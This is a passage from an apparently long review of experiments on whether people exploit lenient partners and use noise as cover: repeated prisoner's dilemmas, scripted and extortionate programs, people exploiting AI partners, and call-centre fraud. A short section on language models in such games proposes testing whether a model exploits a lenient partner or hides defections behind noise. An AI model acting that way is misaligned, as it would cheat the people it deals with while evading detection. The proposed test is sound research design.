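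Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the market and the trust game in which an excuse had no effect. In both markets, shipped quality dropped sharply in the last ten rounds, when sellers had little time left to profit from a good reputation. Many sellers had evidently been honest because it was profitable. Noise and lenient ratings removed most of that profit, so these sellers had a reason to cheat whether or not they cared about having an excuse. Trustees in a single encounter have no such profit to lose, so those who return the money do so for other reasons, which noise may not affect.

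The size of the possible defection may matter too. In the experiment by van der Weele and colleagues, a trustee who had received a full transfer could return two-thirds of it or nothing. Sellers in the market could ship a few points less than they had promised, and most of the extra cheating under noise was of this kind. The possible gain was far smaller than in the trust game, since at 100 tokens to the euro, shipping 9 points less saved a seller 9 cents. Higher stakes therefore can't explain why noise had more effect in the market, and the low stakes may have made cheating easier to excuse.

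Anonymity doesn't explain the difference either, because participants in both experiments were anonymous. Mans suspects that buyers would be even more lenient in real markets, where they often know the seller's name and have exchanged messages.

Competition explains who bore the cost of cheating better than it explains why sellers cheated. Each seller faced two bidders and no rival, so buyers could not switch to a more honest seller in the same round. They could bid less or not at all, but they did not lower their bids enough to offset the poorer quality.

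Sellers also had less personal obligation to keep their promises. They decided what to ship before anyone had bid, so no particular buyer had yet relied on them. Every seller had to enter a number as their promise, whereas the trustees in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment wrote to one person in their own words. People may be more likely to keep a personal promise than a routine one when noise could hide a breach, but none of these experiments compared the two.

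## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with noise: who exploits leniency

Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma stay together for a whole game, unlike buyers and sellers in the Cologne market, so a player who suspects cheating can retaliate against that partner. The Harvard experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues is the main evidence on whether people exploit leniency in this setting. Most participants were lenient when cooperation was worthwhile, but few seem to have followed a strategy of exploiting that leniency.

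### How patient the players were

The experiment had 384 participants, who played about eight to eleven games each. Every round had a 7/8 chance of leading to another, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Players never met the same partner twice and couldn't influence a later partner indirectly, so they had no reputation to protect beyond the current game.

Each participant played under only one combination of payoffs and error rate. The table shows how often players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, and the estimated total share of players who used an exploitive strategy. The ratio b/c is the benefit of cooperation to the partner divided by its cost to the cooperator. Both measures cover only the last four games of each session, when players had some experience.

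| b/c | Error rate | Players | Cooperated after a first defection | Used an exploitive strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 72 | 29% | 16% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 52 | 63% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 64 | 67% | 5% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 90 | 66% | 3% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 58 | 77% | 9% |
| 4 | 0 | 48 | 42% | 10% |

When the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 4, noise made players much more lenient. Many said in a questionnaire that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. A player who defected once therefore had a good chance of escaping retaliation, and a better chance than without noise. But exploitive strategies were no more common with noise.

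### How the researchers identified strategies

Fudenberg and colleagues inferred players' strategies from their moves, because asking players to choose from a list would have restricted what they did. They drew up 20 strategies, each of which prescribes a move after any history of play. They assumed that every player followed one of these strategies but sometimes chose the other move by mistake, and calculated which mix of strategies made the observed choices most likely. The computer had recorded intended moves, so random switches between intended and actual moves did not distort the estimates.

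Seven of the 20 strategies were exploitive. Five defect first and then follow a cooperative rule such as tit-for-two-tats, one alternates between defection and cooperation, and one cooperates once and then always defects. The researchers included these because some participants had described similar plans.

When b/c was 2 or more, none of the seven had a share significantly different from zero. When it was 1.5, about 10% of players defected first and then played tit-for-tat. That looks more like caution than exploitation, because constant defection is the only equilibrium in that game and few of the other players were lenient.

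When the researchers tested the method on simulated players, it reliably found only strategies that at least 5% of the players used. It could therefore have missed several rare forms of exploitation, although the totals in the table make a common one unlikely.

In 2016, Camerer and co-authors repeated the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues with participants at the California Institute of Technology. A public register of replications lists the attempt as successful, meaning it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but this criterion does not test the estimated share of each strategy. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) describe the replication as nearly exact, but their own participants in Nottingham were much less cooperative under the same rules. With b/c at 2, 47% cooperated in the first round, compared with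 75% at Harvard. Arechar and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the participants or the lengths of the games.

### What exploitation would have paid

Fudenberg and colleagues simulated how each strategy would have scored against the mix of partners that players actually faced. The table gives the expected points per game at an error rate of 1/8.

| Strategy | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
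|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best exploitive strategy | 2.89 | 9.54 | 14.87 | 29.73 |
| Best lenient strategy | 2.37 | 9.03 | 14.72 | 29.67 |
| Always cooperate | −1.25 | 6.92 | 13.27 | 28.13 |
| Grim | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |

Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, exploitation would have paid slightly better. The best cooperative strategy earned 5.3% less than the best exploitive one when b/c was 2, 0.9% less at 2.5, and 0.2% less at 4. Since 30 points were worth a dollar, a player who exploited partners in every game would have gained about 20, 5 and 2 cents per session, respectively.

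Nobody could have learned from experience of an advantage of only 0.06 points a game, because scores varied far more than that with the length of the game. With b/c at 4, two players who always meant to cooperate could expect about 26 points each from a game of five rounds and 58 from a game of eleven, and games of both lengths were common.

Lenient players also did well despite the defectors among their partners. Lenient strategies earned less than strict ones only when b/c was 1.5, where constant defection earned the most. Always cooperating earned less than waiting for a second or third defection before retaliating. When b/c was 2, a player who always cooperated could expect to earn 23% less than one who used the best lenient strategy.

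### What participants wrote about their own play

Exploitation looks more common in the participants' own accounts than in the estimates. Fudenberg and colleagues reproduce about a hundred descriptions by people who played with noise and a benefit-to-cost ratio of at least 2. By a rough count, six mention disguising a defection as an error. One participant cooperated for two or three rounds before defecting because "it would look more like it was unintentional." Another, who played with an error rate of 1/16, defected about every fourth round and then went back to cooperating so that the partner would blame the computer.

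About a dozen others describe planned defections without mentioning errors. Some wanted to earn a partner's trust before defecting, and others switched to defection when they thought the game was about to end. Of the 264 people who played under those conditions, only these hundred or so answered the optional question, so they may not be typical. Their descriptions also don't show how often they carried out their plans.

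Even so, the list of 20 strategies could not have captured most of these plans, because it had no strategy that cooperates for several rounds, defects once, and then cooperates again. The method would probably have classified such a player as cooperative and treated the planned defections as mistakes.

The estimated rate of mistakes gives a rough idea of how much exploitation this could hide. In the follow-up experiment by Rand and colleagues, some players could see their partners' intentions, which makes it pointless to pass off a defection as an accident. The table shows how often players departed from the strategies the researchers assigned to them.

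| Condition | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 6% | 5% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 4% | 7% |
| Errors, intentions hidden | 10% | 9% |

Players departed from their strategies most often when errors could hide what they were doing. The difference is small, but a few dishonest players could produce it. If one player in six slipped in a defection every fourth round, the rate of departures would rise by about 4 percentage points. The difference could also arise without dishonesty, because players who had to guess their partners' intentions used more complicated strategies, which a fixed list describes less well. In some departures, players cooperated when their strategy called for defection.

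### Occasional defection in networks

Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, measured occasional defection directly. They divided 384 students in Singapore into groups of 12 who played for at least 25 rounds. Each round, students chose one move for all their linked partners. They could see each partner's last five moves and could occasionally cut a link or propose a new one. In half of the groups, the computer switched 15% of moves.

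The researchers counted how often students chose to defect when their record showed cooperation in at least four of the last five rounds. They called these defections opportunistic play.

| Chances to change partners | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 14% | 33% |
| Frequent | 16% | 30% |

Gallo and colleagues concluded that players were hiding occasional defections behind the noise. Some may have been, but the increase in occasional defections is an upper estimate of this behavior, because students also saw more accidental defections by their partners, which gave more of them a reason to retaliate. Noise also makes a good record less informative, because some students with four cooperative moves out of five had meant to cooperate less often.

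These students had a lot of room to defect, because students who could cut a link to someone with such a good record did so only about 2% of the time, with or without noise. But noise made students less likely to punish a partner's defection by defecting in return. Some may have defected more because they were less likely to be punished this way, and not because they felt they had an excuse.

Noise also helped students who rarely cooperated. In the groups where students could change partners often, noise made them less likely to drop someone who had cooperated at most once in the last five rounds, and more likely to propose a new link to such a person. Students who had cooperated in the first round tended to cluster together only when there was no noise. Defectors could therefore keep cooperative partners for longer, whether or not they meant to exploit leniency.

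### The players who always defected

The clearest change in the Harvard experiment was an increase in open defection. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, an estimated 7% of players always defected when there were no errors, 5% when the error rate was 1/16, and 23% when it was 1/8. If these players were using errors as an excuse, noise would have done considerable damage even without subtle exploitation.

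Always defecting is a poor way to pass off deliberate defections as errors, though, because even a patient partner will stop believing they are accidents after two or three rounds. A player who wanted to seem honest would have to cooperate most of the time. Players could also have blamed errors when the error rate was 1/16, where they were most lenient, but always defecting was no more common there than without errors.

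One participant explained that there was no incentive to be nice because the game was anonymous and the computer might change the choice anyway. Such a player may want an excuse for its own sake, as dictators in one-shot games seem to, and may not care how long the partner believes it.

Lower returns from cooperation do not explain the increase well either. Even at an error rate of 1/8, mutual cooperation was worth 4.5 points a round more than mutual defection, and players who always defected missed out on most of that gain. They earned about 0.9 points a round less than other players, or nearly $3 over a session. Always defecting also did not become consistently less common as b/c rose, as it should have if low returns were the reason. At an error rate of 1/8, the share of players who always defected was 17% when b/c was 2, 14% when it was 2.5, and 23% when it was 4.

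Rand and colleagues test this more directly, because making intentions visible changes neither the payoffs nor the number of accidents. The table compares the estimated shares of players who always defected.

| Condition | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 18% | 7% |
| Errors, intentions visible | 18% | 10% |
| Errors, intentions hidden | 29% | 23% |

Most of the increase disappeared when players could see what their partners had intended, so the lower payoff per round cannot be the main cause. But the comparison is imprecise, because with b/c at 4, the 13-point gap between hidden and visible intentions has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. Making intentions visible also has effects other than removing noise as an excuse for defecting.

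Visible intentions probably matter most because they help players learn what other people are like. By Fudenberg and colleagues' calculations, with b/c at 4 and an error rate of 1/8, someone choosing only between tit-for-tat and always defecting should pick always defecting only if they expect at least 83% of others to do the same. The true share was 23%, so players who made that choice would have had to be extremely pessimistic. Noise gave them a reason to stay pessimistic, because they could dismiss a partner's cooperation as an accident. One participant, in the setting where b/c was 2.5, reported defecting every time and assuming that any cooperation by a partner was unintentional.

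Other players learned a little from cooperative partners. At an error rate of 1/8, they opened with cooperation 72% of the time if their previous partner had too, and 65% of the time if not. But among those who defected in more than 85% of rounds, meeting a cooperative partner had no detectable positive effect.

Noise can also make players less forgiving, depending on what it hides. In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) added a random amount to each player's earnings and did not show players their partners' choices. Most players used tit-for-tat without this noise, but more always defected when it was added, and those who responded to their partner's play mostly used unforgiving strategies such as grim.

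Evans and Sesmero suggest that some players expected to defect undetected, while others defected first because they feared their partners would cheat undetected. Their results don't show how much each motive contributed. The noise was not especially good cover, since in their worked example a player who cooperates can tell for certain what the partner did about 73% of the time.

### When players can claim that it was an accident

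In the Harvard experiment, players who defected on purpose could only hope that their partners would take it for an error. Arechar and colleagues let some players claim that it was one. Their 312 participants in Nottingham played with an error rate of 1/8, and about half had to send a message with every move saying which option they had chosen. The partner saw the message next to the actual move but could not check whether it was true.

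Nearly all participants lied at least once (98% when b/c was 1.5 and 92% when it was 2). In almost every lie, a player who had chosen to defect claimed to have chosen to cooperate. Players made this false claim with about 40% of their deliberate defections, and with more than half of those that were their first defection of the game. As a result, when a partner defected and claimed to have meant to cooperate, the defection was accidental in only 8% of cases when b/c was 1.5 and 24% when it was 2.

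Players gave the claim some weight, but only briefly. The table shows how often they cooperated after a partner defected, depending on what the partner had said and done.

| Partner's last two rounds | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated honestly, then defected and claimed an accident | 31% | 52% |
| Cooperated honestly, then defected and admitted it | 14% | 29% |
| Defected and claimed an accident both times | 7% | 16% |

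When the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 2, claiming an accident after a good round made a partner much more likely to cooperate than admitting the defection did. A second claim in a row had very little effect. Players therefore accepted about one excuse at a time, which limits what a liar can gain but still rewards someone who spaces out their defections.

These lies show that many people will use an excuse when it takes no planning, but not that they were working out how much their partners would tolerate. Someone who intends to defect in every round can add a false claim without losing anything, and many of the lies may have come from such players. The opportunity to lie did not ruin cooperation. With b/c at 2, messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 33% to 44%. With b/c at 1.5, the share was 21% with messages and 25% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

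### Why planned exploitation may be rare

Fudenberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the lack of exploitive strategies. These strategies may not fit people's intuitions about how to cooperate, the gain from them was tiny, and players had not finished learning. A player may also reasonably prefer a strategy that doesn't exploit anyone when the two earn almost the same. The researchers left the question for later work.

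The size of the gain explains the results best when b/c was 2.5 or 4. It explains them less well when b/c was 2, because the exploitive strategies were still almost absent even though their advantage was 5.3%. Even then, a player would have needed to notice a difference of half a point per game. Players also made their choices in 1.3 seconds on average, which left little time to plan a deception rather than follow a habit.

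Another obstacle is that a cheat can't easily tell which kind of lenient partner they are facing. Suppose b/c is 4, the error rate is 1/8, and both players have been cooperating. Defecting once saves 1.5 points on average. A partner who plays tit-for-two-tats retaliates only if another defection follows, and stops after one round if the cheat cooperates again. Allowing for that risk, the cheat still gains about 1.1 points.

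Now suppose the partner cooperates until two consecutive rounds each include a defection by either player, and then defects forever. This partner is just as lenient about the first defection, but there is then a 23% chance that an accidental defection by either player in the next round will end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that defecting once against this partner lowers a player's expected total from 34.1 points to 32.9.

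Forgiving and unforgiving patient partners behave the same way until they start punishing, and by then it is too late for a cheat to choose between them. Harvard players used both kinds of strategy, along with versions that waited for a third defection, so a cheat could not safely assume that a patient partner would also be forgiving.

Noise therefore protects some lenient players. Without errors, a partner who defects forever after two bad rounds in a row is easy to exploit, because a cheat can defect once and be sure of avoiding the second bad round. With errors, the cheat can pass off the first defection as a mistake, but an accidental defection may make the next round bad too and trigger permanent defection. When b/c is 4, this risk makes the partner's strategy an equilibrium at error rates between about 3% and 28%.

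Kindness is a less likely explanation for the players' patience, because participants who gave more in a dictator game at the end of the session were no more lenient than those who gave less. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that leniency was mainly strategic. The experiment by Rand and colleagues supports this, because patience depended heavily on doubt about whether a partner had meant to defect. With b/c at 4, players who could see that a partner had defected on purpose cooperated in the next round only 28% of the time.

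This does not show whether a dislike of cheating stops people from exploiting a lenient partner. To find out, researchers would need to make exploitation profitable and easy to recognise, for example by pairing people with a partner whose leniency never changes.

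## Experiments with partners programmed to forgive or never retaliate

In some experiments, the lenient partner is a computer program or a person following a script. The experimenter decides in advance how much this partner will forgive, and the rule doesn't change however badly the other player behaves. This makes exploitation easy to measure. It also gives players time to learn how much they can get away with. Players may have lacked that time in the Harvard experiment, where few seem to have exploited lenient partners.

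Most of these games have no errors, so the results show whether people exploit leniency but not whether they use noise as cover.

### Partners who always cooperate

In the 1960s, psychologists tested whether a player could win over an opponent by never retaliating, as Shure, Meeker and Hansford (1965) did in *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games*. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, cite that experiment and several others as evidence that competitive players, and players who care only about their own earnings, exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Reychler (1979), in *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution*, later tested eight factors that might restrain a pacifist's opponent.

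Keiffer and Deutsch recruited participants from Teachers College at Columbia University and from the actors' union in New York. In the standard version of their game, each player earned 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 cents if both defected. If only one player defected, that player earned 20 cents and the other lost 20. Participants thought they were playing another person, but they played 30 rounds against a fixed program. The table shows how often they cooperated.

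| Partner's program | First five rounds | Last five rounds | All 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| Tit-for-tat | 47% | 80% | 72% |
| Always defect | 43% | 7% | 27% |

A participant who always defected against the unconditional cooperator would have earned $6, compared with $3 for always cooperating. On average, participants defected in 43% of rounds, earning about $4.28 and leaving the partner with a loss of about 85 cents.

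Participants varied widely around the average. One cooperated with the pacifist only once in 30 rounds, while another cooperated every time. Keiffer and Deutsch point out that an unconditional cooperator rewards whatever a player does first, so the player has little reason to change. Consistent with this, cooperation with the pacifist stayed almost level, whereas it would be expected to fall if people were gradually learning to exploit their partner. Cooperation rose steeply against tit-for-tat, which retaliated against defection. Five of the six participants cooperated in at least 19 rounds, and the sixth cooperated once.

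Each row of the table describes only six people, because Keiffer and Deutsch had to discard most of their data. Everyone played against several programs in turn, and people who had just faced one that always defected played very differently against the next.

How the researchers described the payoffs also made a big difference. In two other versions, they listed what each choice did for each player instead of showing the combined results:

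- In one version, cooperating gave the participant nothing and the other player 10 cents, while defecting gave the participant 10 cents and cost the other player 20. Participants cooperated with the pacifist in 19% of rounds.
- In another, cooperating gave the participant 10 cents and the other player nothing, while defecting gave the participant 20 cents and cost the other player 30. Participants cooperated with the pacifist in 87% of rounds.

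When both players' choices are added up, the two versions have the same payoffs as the standard game. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that defecting looked greedier in the second version because it widened the gap between the players by 50 cents. In that version, tit-for-tat got only 45% cooperation, about half as much as the pacifist. Participants may have taken the partner's retaliation as a sign that greed was acceptable, but Keiffer and Deutsch had no data to check this.

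### Refusing to retaliate without rewarding aggression

A player who doesn't want to retaliate can still avoid being an easy target. Deutsch (1966), in *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*, describes an experiment on this with a game in which players could help, attack, threaten or defend themselves. An accomplice of the experimenter followed one of several scripts:

- **Turn the Other Cheek:** answer attacks and threats by doing something that rewards the attacker, and cooperate otherwise.
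- **Nonpunitive:** answer attacks and threats by defending oneself, without hitting back, and otherwise do as the other player does.
- **Deterrent:** threaten the other player after any uncooperative act, counterattack when attacked, and cooperate in response to cooperation.

In further conditions, the accomplice behaved aggressively for 15 rounds, then disarmed and switched to Turn the Other Cheek or the nonpunitive script.

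The nonpunitive script drew the most cooperation, according to Keiffer and Deutsch's summary. Deutsch attributed this to the script neither returning hostility nor letting the other player gain from it. A partner who can keep a defector from gaining without punishing them can forgo punishment more often. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, however, the only way to stop a defector from gaining is to defect too, so self-defense and retaliation are the same move.

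*Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967), the following year's status report, openly describes the experiment's flaws. Men and women were unevenly spread across the conditions, and the researchers had dropped many participants who cooperated so readily that they never saw how the accomplice would respond to an attack. The results had also matched the researchers' expectations so closely that they worried they had influenced participants, so they automated the procedure and ran the experiment again. The new results were very similar, except that Turn the Other Cheek was less effective when it followed an aggressive start.

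Bixenstine and Gaebelein (1971), in *Strategies of "real" opponents in eliciting cooperative choice*, studied partners who are slow to retaliate and slow to forgive. Suppose such a partner, playing with the Harvard payoffs of b = 8 and c = 2, retaliates after two defections in a row and cooperates again only after two cooperations in a row. To win the partner back, a player must cooperate twice while the partner defects, and so earns 16 points less than under mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-two-tats, the player needs only one such round and loses 8 points.

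A player who misjudges how much the partner will tolerate therefore loses more when the partner is slow to forgive. When there are no errors, slow forgiveness does not stop a player from alternating between defection and cooperation.

### Generous and extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested programs that forgive some defections but not enough to make defecting worthwhile. Sixty biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The researchers did not tell the students how long the game would last or that their partner was a computer.

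Two of the programs were generous and two were extortionate, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered shortly before. An extortionate strategy cooperates often enough that its partner earns most by always cooperating, but defects often enough to earn more than its partner. The table shows how likely each program was to cooperate.

| Previous round | Strongly generous | Mildly generous | Mildly extortionate | Strongly extortionate |
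|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first round) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 86% | 69% |
| Only the student defected | 18% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the program defected | 100% | 100% | 79% | 54% |
| Both defected | 36% | 15% | 0% | 0% |

Even the strongly generous program defected 82% of the time after a round in which only the student had defected. It was therefore more forgiving than lenient, and students could not earn more in the long run by defecting against it. For every 3 cents the program earned below the payoff for mutual cooperation, the student earned about 1 cent below it.

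Students seem to have worked this out, or at least acted as if they had. They cooperated with the generous programs in 53% of the first ten rounds and 76% of the last ten. By then more than 63% were cooperating every time, and only 1 student in 30 never did. The students still earned more than the programs, because they defected now and then and the programs sometimes didn't retaliate. Against the strongly generous program, they earned about 28 cents a round and the program earned 24.

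The extortionate programs earned more than their partners but did worse overall than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate one earned 19 cents a round to the student's 13. Students cooperated with the extortionate programs 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the generous ones, and a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Against the strongly extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

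Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal as costly punishment, driven partly by a wish for fair outcomes. But much of it could come from students copying their partner's last move. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their partner had cooperated and 22% after a defection. The extortionate programs always opened with defection and never ended a run of mutual defection, so a student who copied their moves would soon get stuck defecting, whatever the student thought about fairness.

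The mildly extortionate program would have been harder to recognise in a noisy game. After mutual cooperation it defected 14% of the time, only slightly more than an honest partner would by accident at an error rate of 1/8. Students would still have recognised it because it never made the first move towards cooperation. Hilbe's game had no accidental defections, so students had no reason to excuse even a single one.

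People's willingness to resist extortion also depends on how the game rewards them. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports an experiment in which the player who finished ahead received a bonus. With the bonus, extortion persisted, although partners could still punish it by defecting.

### When people know that the partner is a machine

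People may treat a program differently when they know it is one. When other researchers told participants that their partner was a computer and let them play for long enough, an extortionate program earned more than a generous one. After a period of learning, participants cooperated with both programs about equally often. People may therefore resent unfair treatment less when it comes from a computer, although the longer game also gave participants more time to learn which choices earned them more.

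Knowing that the partner is a machine can also make its leniency easier to work out. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies*, 41 young people from the Mannheim and Heidelberg area knowingly played a computer that copied their last move only some of the time. Constant defection earns the most if the computer copies too rarely, and participants' choices shifted as this predicts. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) went further and told participants the partner's exact strategy, grim, which never forgives. Participants could therefore weigh one gain from defecting against the loss of all later cooperation without guessing.

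In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and co-authors tested whether Americans exploit machines more readily than they exploit people. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan for *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), comparing 600 participants there with 604 from the American study. Each participant played once, either with another person or with what the researchers described as an AI under development. The AI cooperated exactly as often as people in the same role had, so the only difference was what participants were told about their partner.

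In their trust game, the truster could stop the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or trust the trustee. The trustee could then choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the truster with nothing. The table shows how many trustees took the 100 points when trusted.

| Trustee's country | Human truster | AI truster |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 66% |
| Japan | 34% | 44% |

Pessimism can't explain the American result, since these trustees already knew that the AI had cooperated, and 83% had predicted that it would. Americans who exploited an AI reported little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not think exploitation can hurt a machine.

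In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 36% of Americans cooperated with the AI and 49% with another person. The difference is statistically significant in the researchers' one-sided test but not quite significant in a two-sided test. In Japan, the two rates were almost identical.

The trust game does not fully support the abstract's claim that the greater exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The 10-point gap among Japanese trustees could be due to chance, but the data also fit a substantial real difference. The comparison does establish that the gap was smaller in Japan than in the United States.

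These results suggest that it is risky to substitute a program for a human partner when participants know it is a program, at least with American participants, who may exploit it far more freely than a person. Hiding that the partner is a program avoids this problem only if participants believe they are playing a person. Some may suspect they are not, especially when the partner keeps cooperating after many defections in a row.

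### Language models as players

Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In these September 2025 results, the models scored as well as the best-known strategies and sometimes better. They tended not to defect first, retaliated when provoked, and were generous. When an opponent switched strategy in the middle of a game, the models adjusted within a few rounds. A player needs this ability to exploit a lenient partner, but a model that has it won't necessarily do so.

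*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) used 13 fixed strategies as opponents in its cooperation games. They included some that a model could gain by exploiting: unconditional cooperation, a version of tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections, and a majority rule that cooperates as long as the other player has cooperated more than half the time. The main finding was that models converged on competitive rationality but differed in cooperation, both between companies and between generations of models.

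These opponents differ greatly in how much a player could gain by exploiting them. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The benefit-to-cost ratio is then 3, so in a long game without errors a partner could safely forgive up to 67% of defections. A partner that forgives 10% is far below that limit, so a model that cooperates with it may only be maximising its score.

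The majority rule is a much better test. A player who defects in just under half of all rounds keeps this partner cooperating and averages almost 3.5 points a round instead of 3, while the partner's average falls to about 1.5. A model that settled into this pattern would be exploiting its partner. The same set-up could also test whether a model uses noise as cover for defection, if experimenters added errors and compared games in which the partner can see the model's intended moves with games in which it cannot.

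A model's instructions matter as much as its opponent. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) used the payoffs in this example in games of 100 rounds, with open models from the Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. The prompt called the options blue and yellow to make models less likely to recognise the game. It also told each model that it was a human with a limited ability to work out the best strategy. This suited the study's aim of testing whether models reproduce human patterns of cooperation. But a model that defected under this prompt might be imitating a person, so its choices would be weak evidence of how it would treat a lenient partner when acting for a company or a government.

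## Field experiments in call centres and sick pay

In most laboratory games, people can gain only a few cents or euros by exploiting a lenient partner, and they have about an hour to work out how. Employees and people on sick leave face similar choices for months, with their wages at stake. In two field experiments, a fundraising company and Swedish insurance offices became more lenient towards claims that might have been honest, and researchers measured how people responded.

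### Callers who could invent pledges

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes a fundraising company with 16 call centres, where employees phoned people to ask for donations to charities. The company paid callers a bonus for the pledges they reported, before any of the money arrived, so a caller could earn more by inventing pledges. To prevent this, head office phoned some of the supposed donors and took any pledge they disowned out of the caller's bonus count. It seldom took further action, because donors sometimes changed their minds and a disowned pledge did not prove that the caller had cheated. Only callers with an unusually large number of disowned pledges risked dismissal.

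Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough. In June 1994 the company began checking 25% of pledges at four centres but told callers and their supervisors about only some of the results. The company therefore appeared to callers to be checking 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of pledges, depending on the centre. The rate had been 10% everywhere before the experiment, and neither the callers nor their supervisors knew that anything had changed.

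The company counted a pledge as suspicious if the phone number was dead, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information, but not if the donor had changed their mind. The table covers 156 callers who answered a survey. Callers heard about failed checks at the end of each week, so they could not yet have noticed the change in the first week.

| Apparent checking rate | Callers | Suspicious pledges, first week | Suspicious pledges, second week | Callers whose number rose |
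|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39 | 81 | 124 | 16 (41%) |
| 2% | 40 | 32 | 11 | 4 (10%) |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 54 | 11 (22%) |
| 10% (no change) | 27 | 17 | 28 | 9 (33%) |

Suspicious pledges rose by about half at the centre where checking seemed to have stopped. Bad luck does not explain the rise, because the number of donors there who had changed their minds fell from 40 to 27. But the two weeks are weak evidence on their own. The same centre already had by far the most suspicious pledges before callers could have noticed anything, and suspicious pledges rose by an even larger proportion at the centre where nothing had changed.

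The rest of the 14-week experiment gives better evidence. After eight weeks the company changed the apparent rates at three of the four centres, which let Nagin and colleagues compare the same callers under different rates. Using only the differences created by the company's choice of rates, they estimated that each suspicious pledge a caller got away with led to about 0.7 more the following week. In weekly data from all 16 centres, there were 3 more suspicious pledges for every 100 that donors confirmed when the apparent rate was zero than when it was 25%. The average was only about 2 per 100. Rates above zero had smaller effects, which did not shrink steadily as the rate rose, since cheating was more common at 5% than at 2%.

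Callers had to discover the leniency themselves, which may be why zero stood out. Nagin and colleagues consider a caller who invents four pledges a week while the company checks 10%. That caller has about a 25% chance of hearing of no failed checks in a given week, so one such week is weak evidence of leniency. If three such callers compare notes, the chance that none has heard of a failed check under the old rate is only 1.6%.

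The experiment measures how people exploit leniency, not how they use noise as cover. Donors could change their minds throughout the experiment, so callers at every centre had the same excuse. The experiment varied whether callers seemed likely to lose money.

### The callers who cheated and those who did not

At the centre with no apparent checks, 23 of the 39 callers did not increase their suspicious pledges. The other 16 are an upper estimate of those who took advantage, because suspicious pledges also rose for a third of callers where the checking rate stayed the same.

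A minority of callers accounted for most of the cheating. Across the four centres, 58 of the 156 callers (37%) got away with at least one suspicious pledge in the first week, and this group made 76% of the suspicious pledges in the second. At the centre with no apparent checks, these callers averaged 5.3 suspicious pledges in the second week, against 0.7 for everyone else. Since the company was checking a quarter of all pledges, their true average was probably around 21. Over the whole experiment, the median caller had almost no suspicious pledges in a typical week.

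Callers' opinions of the company partly predicted who would cheat. The survey asked whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Among callers with worse than average opinions, each suspicious pledge they got away with in the first week was associated with 1.6 more in the second, compared with 0.9 among those with better opinions. Both figures include people who would have cheated in both weeks anyway, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

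Nagin and colleagues expected callers with the most to lose to be the most careful, but found the reverse. Callers who thought it would be hard to find a similar job responded more strongly than those who thought it would be easy (1.3 against 0.7). The researchers therefore suspect that a good opinion of the employer works through conscience, by making cheating feel worse, and not through fear of losing a valued job. They could not test this directly, because the experiment did not assign callers their opinions, and someone who already cheats may find it convenient to think badly of the company.

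### Two weeks at home without a doctor's certificate

The Swedish experiment was much larger and simpler. In 1988, Sweden's public insurance paid most employees 90% of their wages when they were ill, and many had an agreement that covered about 10% more. For the first week, the insurance offices took people's word that they were ill. Anyone who stayed at home longer needed a doctor's certificate by the eighth day.

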